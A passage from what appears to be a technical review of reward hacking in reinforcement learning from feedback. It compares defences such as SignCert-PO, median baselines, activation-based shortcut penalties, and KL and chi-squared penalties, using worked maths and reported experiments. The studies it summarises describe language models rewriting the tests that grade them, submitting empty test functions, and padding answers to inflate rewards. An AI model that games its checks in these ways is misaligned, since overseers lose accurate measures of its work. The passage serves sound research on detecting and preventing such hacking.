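|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | correct |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | wrong |
| 4 (hack) | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.7 | wrong |

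An error of size $e$ on one response raises that response's advantage by $e(1-1/G)$ and lowers all the others by $e/G$. Here $e$ is 1.2, so the group mean rises by 0.3, more than the second and third summaries' true lead over the mean. A larger group dilutes a single error, but it doesn't help if the policy writes the hack a quarter of the time, because a group of 16 then contains about four hacks and the mean rises by 0.3 again.

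Random errors can flip signs too, mostly when responses are nearly tied. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the probability that a noisy judge gives a response the correct sign. If the true advantage is $A^*$ and the noise has standard deviation $\tau$, it is

$$P(\text{correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|A^*|}{\tau\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take noise of 0.05 and a group of eight. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4, a response one standard deviation from the mean almost never gets the wrong sign. If it has one of 0.02, as on the near-tied prompt in the previous section, the sign is wrong 33% of the time, and more often for responses closer to the mean.

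Random flips mostly slow learning down. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still score higher on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that under such noise GRPO and Dr. GRPO still improve on the reference model, but settle at a lower success rate than they would without it. This improvement is not guaranteed when the reward is consistently biased.

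The best causal evidence that wrong signs do harm comes from *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school maths and reversed the signs of a random share of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the share grew, and reversing 5% of the signs lowered it by about 4%.

Kim was mainly concerned with small groups, where one high score can shift the mean even if every reward is correct. MC-GRPO therefore uses the group's median as the baseline and divides by the median distance from it. This raised accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with two responses per prompt but made almost no difference with eight.

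For the four summaries, the median baseline of 0.45 gives advantages of −0.25, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.85 before scaling. This restores the correct sign for the third summary but not the second, and it increases the hack's advantage. Dividing by the median distance from the baseline, 0.15, raises the hack's advantage to 5.7, compared with 1.67 under GRPO. A median baseline reduces how much an inflated score distorts the other responses' advantages, but it can't correct the inflated score.

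### How SignCert-PO finds fragile signs

Ono and colleagues try to identify unreliable signs from the reward model itself. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. That layer is usually linear. The rest of the model turns a response into a feature vector $h$, and the last layer computes the score $w^\top h+b$. If its weights change from $w$ to $w+\delta$, the Dr. GRPO advantage (score minus group mean) becomes

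$$A_j(w+\delta)=A_j(w)+\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. For a given length of $\delta$, the change has the largest effect when $\delta$ points along $h_j-\bar h$ or directly against it. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

This radius is small if the score is close to the group mean, or if the response's features are unusual for its group. SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its worst value over all last layers within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one:

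$$\tilde A_j=A_j-\operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\epsilon\,\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j$$

The weight in brackets is near 1 when the sign is robust, 0 when the radius equals $\epsilon$, and negative when the radius is smaller. A negative weight means that changing the reward model's last layer by no more than $\epsilon$ could move the response to the other side of the group mean, so the update reverses the sign of its advantage. The method sets $\epsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch, so a quantile of 0.4 gives 40% of the responses a negative weight.

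This reverses the sign of small advantages, though Ono and colleagues describe it as down-weighting. A response with a reward just above the mean becomes less likely, and one just below the mean becomes more likely. Doubt about the sign would justify a weight of zero, so reversing it goes further than the argument requires.

Suppose the first three summaries are each at a distance of 0.5 from the average features, and the hack is at 1.4 because it is unusual.

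| Response | True advantage | Proxy advantage | Radius | New advantage, ε = 0.3 | New advantage, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 4 (hack) | −0.2 | +0.7 | 0.5 | +0.28 | −0.14 |

With the smaller $\epsilon$, the third summary's advantage regains its correct sign and the hack loses more than half its advantage. With the larger $\epsilon$, every sign is correct. But these corrections depend on the hack having unusual features. If its distance were also 0.5, its radius would be 1.4, the largest in the group, and SignCert-PO would treat the hack as more reliable than any other response.

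The radius also accounts only for changes to the last layer. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the change needed to flip a sign is never larger, and can be smaller, when it is spread over the whole reward model. The radius is still useful for ranking signs. On 500 prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign survived random changes to all the weights, and signs with larger radii agreed more often with the gold reward model.

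### What the gold-model experiments found

The experiments used the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. The fine-tuned starting model generated the response pairs, and the proxy reward model was the same size as the policy. The policies were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were TL;DR (summarizing Reddit posts) and AlpacaFarm (following general instructions). The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

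Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and three other defences. UWO averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. BSPO restricts the policy to responses that could plausibly have come from the model that generated the training data. AdvPO optimises the worst-case reward over a range of plausible reward models. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above a reference answer.

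| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
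| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO ranks first in five of the six columns, though two of its leads are within the variation between runs. The UWO and BSPO results outside the first two columns come from single runs. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

With Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO finished at 21.0% and SignCert-PO at 60.0%, but their best results during training were much closer, at 55.8% and 62.1%. Most of the 39-point final gap therefore comes from a late decline that SignCert-PO largely avoided, and perfectly timed early stopping would cut the gap to about six points. Avoiding the decline is still a real advantage, because developers can't time the stop perfectly without access to the true reward.

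The exception, Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, shows that too much caution can keep a policy where its reward model is accurate but make it learn less. BSPO clearly did best there, and SignCert-PO did slightly worse than Dr. GRPO even at its best setting. As the quantile rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%, but the win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%.

With Pythia 1B, the share of advantages whose sign disagreed with the gold model grew during Dr. GRPO training and stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. The proxy's accuracy at ranking pairs fell towards chance (50%) under Dr. GRPO and held at around 60% under SignCert-PO. Both measures use each policy's own responses, so they don't establish whether fewer wrong signs kept the policy to responses the proxy ranks more accurately, or whether keeping to such responses led to fewer wrong signs.

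Larger groups did not improve Dr. GRPO's win rate, which was 26.2% with four responses per prompt, 21.0% with eight and 23.2% with 16. One would expect this if the wrong signs came from the reward model rather than from a noisy baseline.

In an ablation with the same model, weighting responses only by the size of their advantage, without using their features, reached 54.3%. This rule produced most of the improvement, even though it can't stop a hack with the largest advantage in its group. The result suggests that small and ambiguous advantages caused much of the harm in this setting, which fits the near-tie problem in the previous section.

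Retraining the proxy reward model worked about as well as treating its rewards as unreliable. When Ono and colleagues retrained the proxy on the policy's latest responses every 100,000 samples, Dr. GRPO reached 57.6% and SignCert-PO reached 62.3%. Each figure comes from a single run.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With $\beta=0.001$, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. With $\beta=0.005$ and $\beta=0.01$, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold reward than Dr. GRPO. At $\beta=0.01$, its final gold reward was −8.4, compared with −12.7 for Dr. GRPO.

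The main reservation is that Ono and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which nobody can do in ordinary RLHF. The choice matters a great deal. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20.3% at a quantile of 0.1 and 60.0% at 0.4. When they trained the proxy for 20 epochs, long enough to overfit, all six quantiles they tried scored between 43% and 56%, below Dr. GRPO's 64%.

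The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of gold model. When Gemma-3-27B, which wasn't used in training, judged the Pythia 1B summaries, SignCert-PO won 43.7% of comparisons, AdvPO 25.1% and Dr. GRPO 13.3%.

### Bringing in evidence beyond a single score

AdvPO and UWO also account for uncertainty in the reward model, but they lower the reward instead of estimating whether each advantage has the correct sign. Ono and colleagues analyse a simple form of this pessimism that scores all responses with one worst-case last layer. This method adds the same correction, $-\epsilon\nabla_\theta\lVert\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert$, to the whole update, regardless of which scores are reliable. AdvPO calibrates its uncertainty on the reward model's training data, so the proof identifies a possible weakness but doesn't establish that AdvPO has it.

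Ensembles have a more obvious weakness, because reward models trained on similar data can share a bias. UWO left Pythia 1B worse than before RL, and using three full-size reward models instead of smaller ones made almost no difference (5.9% compared with 6.1%).

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, take their evidence from the policy's activations. They trained small models on LeetCode problems with GRPO and let the models rewrite the tests that graded their code. The reward, which involved no human preferences, was 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test.

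To detect shortcuts, they wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing someone gaming a metric and the other describing someone serving the metric's purpose. They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of sentence to get a direction, then computed a shortcut score for each response by projecting its hidden state onto that direction. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest response about 97% of the time.

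Their method, Advantage Modification, standardises the shortcut scores within each group to get $z_i$ and reduces the reward of every response above the average before GRPO normalises:

$$r_i'=r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)\quad\text{if } z_i>0$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A second version subtracts $\alpha z_i$ from the reward instead. The table gives results at $\alpha=2$ and results for a language-model judge that penalised suspected hacks. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had write access to the tests and problem-solving when it did not.

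| Training | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama 3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Subtracting | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang credit the multiplying version's success to its focus on high-reward responses, but the signs of the advantages suggest a more specific reason. For example, a successful hack might have a reward of 3.5 and $z=1$, in a group whose other responses compile but fail. Subtracting leaves the hack with 1.5, still above the 0.5 for honest failures, so training continues to reinforce it. Multiplying with $\alpha=1$ leaves 0.94, which is also above 0.5. With $\alpha=2$, the reward becomes −1.6 and the advantage turns negative. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% with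 $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% with $\alpha=2$.

Because the shortcut scores are relative, some responses score above average even when none cheats, and at $\alpha=2$ an honest solution can lose its whole reward. That did little harm in training without write access, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it. A group in which every response hacks is more worrying, because the responses with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward.

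A policy might also learn to hack without raising its shortcut score. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without write access, but those runs gave the policy no incentive to lower the score. They also write that the score comes from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, but that state is identical for every response in a group, so they presumably used a state from the response.

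Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with a single score, the response with the higher reward always gets the larger GRPO advantage, even if it is an exploit. Their method, GPRL, gets extra evidence from the preference data by learning three dimensions of preference. It normalises the advantages on each dimension and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. With equal weights, an exploit with advantages of +1.5, −1 and −1 gets −0.5 in total, so training suppresses it.

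An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GPRL won 56.5% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. GPRL also tightens the KL penalty when one dimension starts to dominate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new advantage calculation. Normalising each dimension separately magnifies small differences between nearly tied responses, as it does when developers combine several rewards.

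These defences need different information, and their blind spots follow from what they use.

| Method | What it needs | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| UWO | Several reward models | Biases that all of them share |
| BSPO | An estimate of what the data-generating model would write | Exploits that this model already produces |
| AdvPO | The reward model's training data | Wrong scores for responses that resemble that data |
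| SignCert-PO | The reward model's last layer and features, and a well-chosen quantile | High-scoring exploits with ordinary features |
| Advantage Modification | The policy's hidden states and example sentences for the unwanted behaviour | Exploits with a low shortcut score, and groups where every response hacks |
| GPRL | A preference model with several dimensions | Exploits that score well on most dimensions |

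## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The defences in the previous section change the advantages of particular responses. A KL penalty limits how far errors in the reward can move the policy, but it doesn't correct those errors. Whether it prevents a hack depends on how likely the hack is under the reference model, how much extra proxy reward the hack earns, and how long training runs.

### The policy that the penalty aims for

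For a single prompt, the penalised objective from the first section becomes

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

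$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. This policy approaches the reference model as $\beta$ grows and concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

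Suppose a hack scores 3 points above every other response. The table gives the hack's probability under the best policy when the reference model produces it once in a thousand responses and when it does so once in ten.

| β | Multiplier, $e^{3/\beta}$ | Hack that starts at 0.1% | Hack that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 22,026 | 96% | almost 100% |

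The rare hack goes from a nuisance to nearly the only response between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.3$. In general, a hack with reference probability $q$ and a lead of $\Delta$ in proxy reward ends up with more than half the probability when

$$\beta<\frac{\Delta}{\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

For the rare hack, this threshold is 0.43. Many of the training runs described below use a $\beta$ of 0.05 or less. At 0.05, a lead of 0.35 is enough for a hack that starts at one in a thousand, and 0.69 is enough for one that starts at one in a million. If the penalty stops a hack at such settings, it is probably because training ended long before the policy reached its optimum.

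### Responses with equal proxy reward keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the two proxy rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the responses are the same as under the reference model for any $\beta$. For example, suppose the reference model solves a coding problem 2% of the time and cheats on it 0.5% of the time, and the grader gives 1 to both and 0 to everything else. The odds of solving to cheating then stay at 4 to 1.

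| Policy | Solution | Hack | Hack's share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.0% | 0.5% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 5.2% | 1.3% | 20% |
| β = 0.3 | 33.5% | 8.4% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 20% |

When a hack and an honest solution score the same, a larger $\beta$ reduces both by the same proportion, so the KL penalty doesn't change the ratio of hacks to solutions. The penalty can still limit a hack that scores *better* than honest work.

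Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this result as a baseline for measuring what training does. They point out that although the odds stay the same within each prompt, a hack rate pooled over all prompts can still change, because training raises the number of rewarded responses more on some prompts than on others. In their setting, this effect alone raised the pooled share of hacks by 0.057.

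Policy-gradient training without a penalty doesn't preserve the odds even on one prompt. Suppose each response has its own logit, as in the four-summary example. If two responses both earn a reward of 1 and the average reward is $V$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of their odds by

$$\eta\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

The odds shift toward the more common response. If a solution has a probability of 10% and a hack has 1%, the odds start at 10 to 1 in favor of the solution, and one step of size 1 raises them to about 10.8 to 1. If the hack is more common, the odds shift toward it instead.

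Because prompts share the model's weights, training on one also affects the others. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using an answer checker instead of human preferences for rewards. There are only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and one fixed wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant.

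Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up 12.8% of the accepted probability on an average problem. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut this share to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems reject that answer and their updates lower its probability on every problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training, with a wide spread between runs. At the next higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, hacking no longer depended on whether problems shared a wrong answer, which is strong evidence that shared weights cause that dependence.

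A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference odds, so it undoes both effects. In the case where training had almost eliminated the hacks, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought their share back to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. By a rough calculation, about 11 points of this loss come from the restored hacks, because with that share of hacks accuracy could reach only about 0.87 even if every answer passed the check. The remaining 5 points come from answers that the checker rejects but the policy still produces because of the penalty.

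A padded or flattering answer can raise the score on nearly every prompt, so the usual exploits of a preference reward model probably resemble the shared wrong answer more than the isolated ones. That would make the penalty more useful in RLHF than the 0.821 suggests. But this extrapolates from a network with about 100,000 parameters, in which Li and colleagues planted the hacks through supervised training.

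### Why no penalty of this kind can guarantee fewer hacks

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the same problem in general, for a checker that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of correct responses and hacks, $p$ their sum, and $q=p_H/p$ the hacked share. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions in weight space that make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. With very small steps and no penalty, the odds of a hack change at the rate

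$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)^\top(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The second term is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, the hacked share falls. Reward increases whether the hacked share rises or falls, so a rising reward curve does not distinguish the two cases.

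Moya and colleagues then prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. Suppose the checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is right. The prompts, samples, rewards and gradients are the same whichever one is right, so an update that makes B less likely reduces hacking if A is right but reduces correct responses if B is right. More data from the same checker doesn't help. The theorem also applies to a KL penalty, because the penalty uses only the policy and the reward.

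The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of right and wrong to responses, but developers usually have some evidence about which responses are right. If they have read a few hundred of the reference model's responses and found no hacks, it is sensible to keep the policy close to that model. The KL penalty then protects against hacking because the reference model rarely hacks. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses and using the resulting labels to correct the update.

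### When reward errors have heavy tails

So far, the hack's lead in proxy reward has been a fixed number, but errors in the proxy may have no natural limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

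The construction moves a small probability $1/t$ onto responses that score above $t$. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, since $\frac{1}{t}\times t=1$. If $Q(t)$ is the reference model's probability of such a response, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{Q(t)}=\frac{-\log Q(t)-\log t}{t}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log Q(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail, $Q(t)=1/t^3$, with an exponential tail, $Q(t)=e^{-t}$. Its last column gives the chi-squared divergence, a different measure of distance.

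| Score threshold, t | KL cost, exponential tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Chi-squared cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

Repeating this with larger and larger amounts of proxy reward gives a policy that scores very high on the proxy but hardly differs from the reference model. The closed-form solution also breaks down, because the sum $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$ and no optimal policy exists.

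The "catastrophic" outcome in the theorem is that optimisation fails to improve true reward. If the extreme scores are pure error, true reward stays about where it was, because almost all responses are unchanged. With a KL divergence of $K$, no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 7 percentage points at $K=0.01$. A collapse in quality would need a larger KL divergence or a true reward with extreme values of its own.

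The opposite result holds when the error is independent of the true reward and has tails light enough for $Z$ to be finite. In that case, $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into a factor for the error and a factor for the true reward, so the best policy improves true reward exactly as if there were no error, and a weaker penalty gives more improvement. Independence is a strong assumption for a reward model that favours length or flattery, since padding may well make an answer worse.

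Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure the tails of real reward models, using a discrete search for token sequences with extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails, so there is no evidence so far that the theorem describes current reward models, though it could apply to rewards that someone builds later. A search can miss rare exploits, so finding a light tail is weaker evidence than finding a heavy one would have been. Rewards from pass-or-fail checks cannot have heavy tails.

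### The chi-squared alternative

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it charges far more for making rare responses common:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

*Correlated Proxies* shows that controlling this quantity gives a guarantee about true reward. Scale both rewards so that under the reference model each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between them. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder $W$, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

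$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.7 and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41 standard deviations. If the policy needed $\chi^2=4$ for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.61, which does not rule out a loss of true reward. The heavy-tailed example shows that no such bound exists for the KL divergence without an assumption about tails. *Correlated Proxies* reports that chi-squared regularisation reduced reward hacking more than KL regularisation did in four settings, one of them RLHF.

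The stronger protection against rare hacks also holds back rare improvements. With a penalty of $\lambda\chi^2$, a response with reference probability $q$ and a lead of $\Delta$ ends at

$$q+\frac{\Delta\,q(1-q)}{2\lambda}$$

until it reaches certainty. For the hack that starts at 0.1% with a lead of 3, $\lambda=0.3$ gives 0.6%, where the KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ gave 96%. The two coefficients are not in comparable units, but the shapes differ in an important way. Doubling the lead doubles the increase under chi-squared, while under KL it squares the multiplier. A brilliant answer that the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts is held back just as firmly as the hack.

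Changing the divergence doesn't solve the problem of equal scores either. Under the chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on that response's reward, so a solution and a hack with the same score keep the same relative probability as in the reference policy.

### Gao and colleagues' measurements

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues is still the starting point for measurements of over-optimisation. Their gold-model experiments used PPO, and they plotted gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, a measure of distance from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

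$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets the later loss. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $bd$. It falls back to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks is very sensitive to $b$. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, gold reward peaks at 3.1, at a KL divergence of 106. With $b=0.25$, it peaks at 5.0, at a KL divergence of 403. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, while a single $a$ fitted all sizes. By this formula, a modest improvement in the reward model can let KL divergence grow several times larger before gold reward starts to fall, and a $\beta$ chosen for one reward model may be quite wrong for the next.

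In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a KL penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward at that divergence. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as unpenalised runs but ended earlier on it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Because it also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the paper's other reinforcement-learning experiments used no KL penalty.

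Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one family of models and one algorithm. PPO's clipping also somewhat restrained the policy in their runs, even without a penalty. The result doesn't establish that KL penalties don't work, although it is often quoted as showing this. A penalty that reliably stops a run near the peak would be valuable, but choosing $\beta$ requires knowing where the peak is, and so does choosing when to stop.

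*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence to reach a similar gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model may therefore have optimised the reward by different amounts, even in experiments that share a reward model.

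### Penalties in recent training runs

Several experiments from 2026 compare outcomes at different values of $\beta$ rather than at equal KL divergence, all using rewards based on rules or program checks. They therefore show how much a penalty reduces improvement, but do not retest Gao and colleagues' finding.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest sweep of the KL coefficient $\beta$ in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their prompts combine a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request, so a bare list of five numbers can earn full reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on these checks, varying $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05, and had a stronger language model rate the answers from 1 to 10.

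| Training | β | Constraints satisfied | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Program checks only | 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Program checks only | 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

A stronger penalty did protect quality, but a penalty strong enough to restore quality to its original level also removed 96% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. One would expect this if the penalty only moves the policy back along the path it took.

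CALIF, their alternative, uses the same frozen reference model to compute how likely the response would be, averaged over tokens, if the prompt contained only the request. A response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if this likelihood falls between two reference points, which come from the reference model's own answers with and without the constraint. A response above the upper point gets no reward at all. Yoon and colleagues report that the method also works with $\beta=0$, so the improvement doesn't depend on an ordinary KL penalty.

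The upper limit matters because the policy can also exploit likelihood. When the reward simply increased with likelihood, the policy wrote repetitive text to which the reference model assigned high probability. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, responses more than tripled in length, and quality fell to 1.91, below the result of training on the checks alone. An ordinary KL penalty is less vulnerable to this because it also penalizes a loss of randomness. Even so, text that is likely under the reference model is not necessarily as good as the text that model generates.

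In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a coding experiment in which hacks and solutions earned the same reward. Qwen3-4B worked on LeetCode problems, and the grader accepted either code that passed the real tests or any test function the model wrote that ran without an error, even an empty one. They evaluated each trained model under four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking, and the table shows the average over all four.

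| Training | Problems solved | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with weight 0.05 | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, persona-preserving penalty with weight 0.05 | 44.2% | below 0.1% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the hack but also most of the accuracy gain. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under every system prompt. However, the gain without the penalty was small and noisy. Unpenalised GRPO gained only 4.5 points on average and nothing under the default prompt, so the loss of accuracy is less certain than the effect on hacking.

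The closed formula predicts hacking on problems the model can't solve, so it doesn't explain the 0%. A successful hack earned 3 points more than code that compiled and failed. Even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the multiplier $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ at this setting is at least $10^{14}$, so on those problems a hack with an initial probability of one in a hundred trillion would still take over at the optimum. The penalty more likely slowed learning enough that the policy never found and reinforced the exploit during its 200 updates. A longer run, or a policy that already hacked occasionally, might have ended differently.

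The persona-preserving penalty in the last row measures the policy's KL divergence from the original model on the training problems, but without the programmer system prompt used in training. This leaves the policy freer under the training prompt, yet hacking almost disappeared there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit in one context makes it rarer in all of them, so training has fewer chances to reward it. They tested their penalty at weights from 0.01 to 1, and 0.01 was enough to keep hacking at or below 0.7% under these system prompts. They report the ordinary penalty only at a weight of 0.05, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the accuracy.

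A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of the answer. With a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.02$, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the fall came from responses without a final answer, whose share rose from 10% to 89%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses grew to the 256-token limit, so many answers may have been cut off.

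This run used one value of $\beta$ and one random seed, so it can't show what a stronger penalty would have done. It does fit the formula's prediction that hacks already common under the reference model require the least KL divergence. Long answers are common there, unlike a fake test function, so the policy can move towards them without diverging much. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007 (probably an average per token).

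### How much protection to expect

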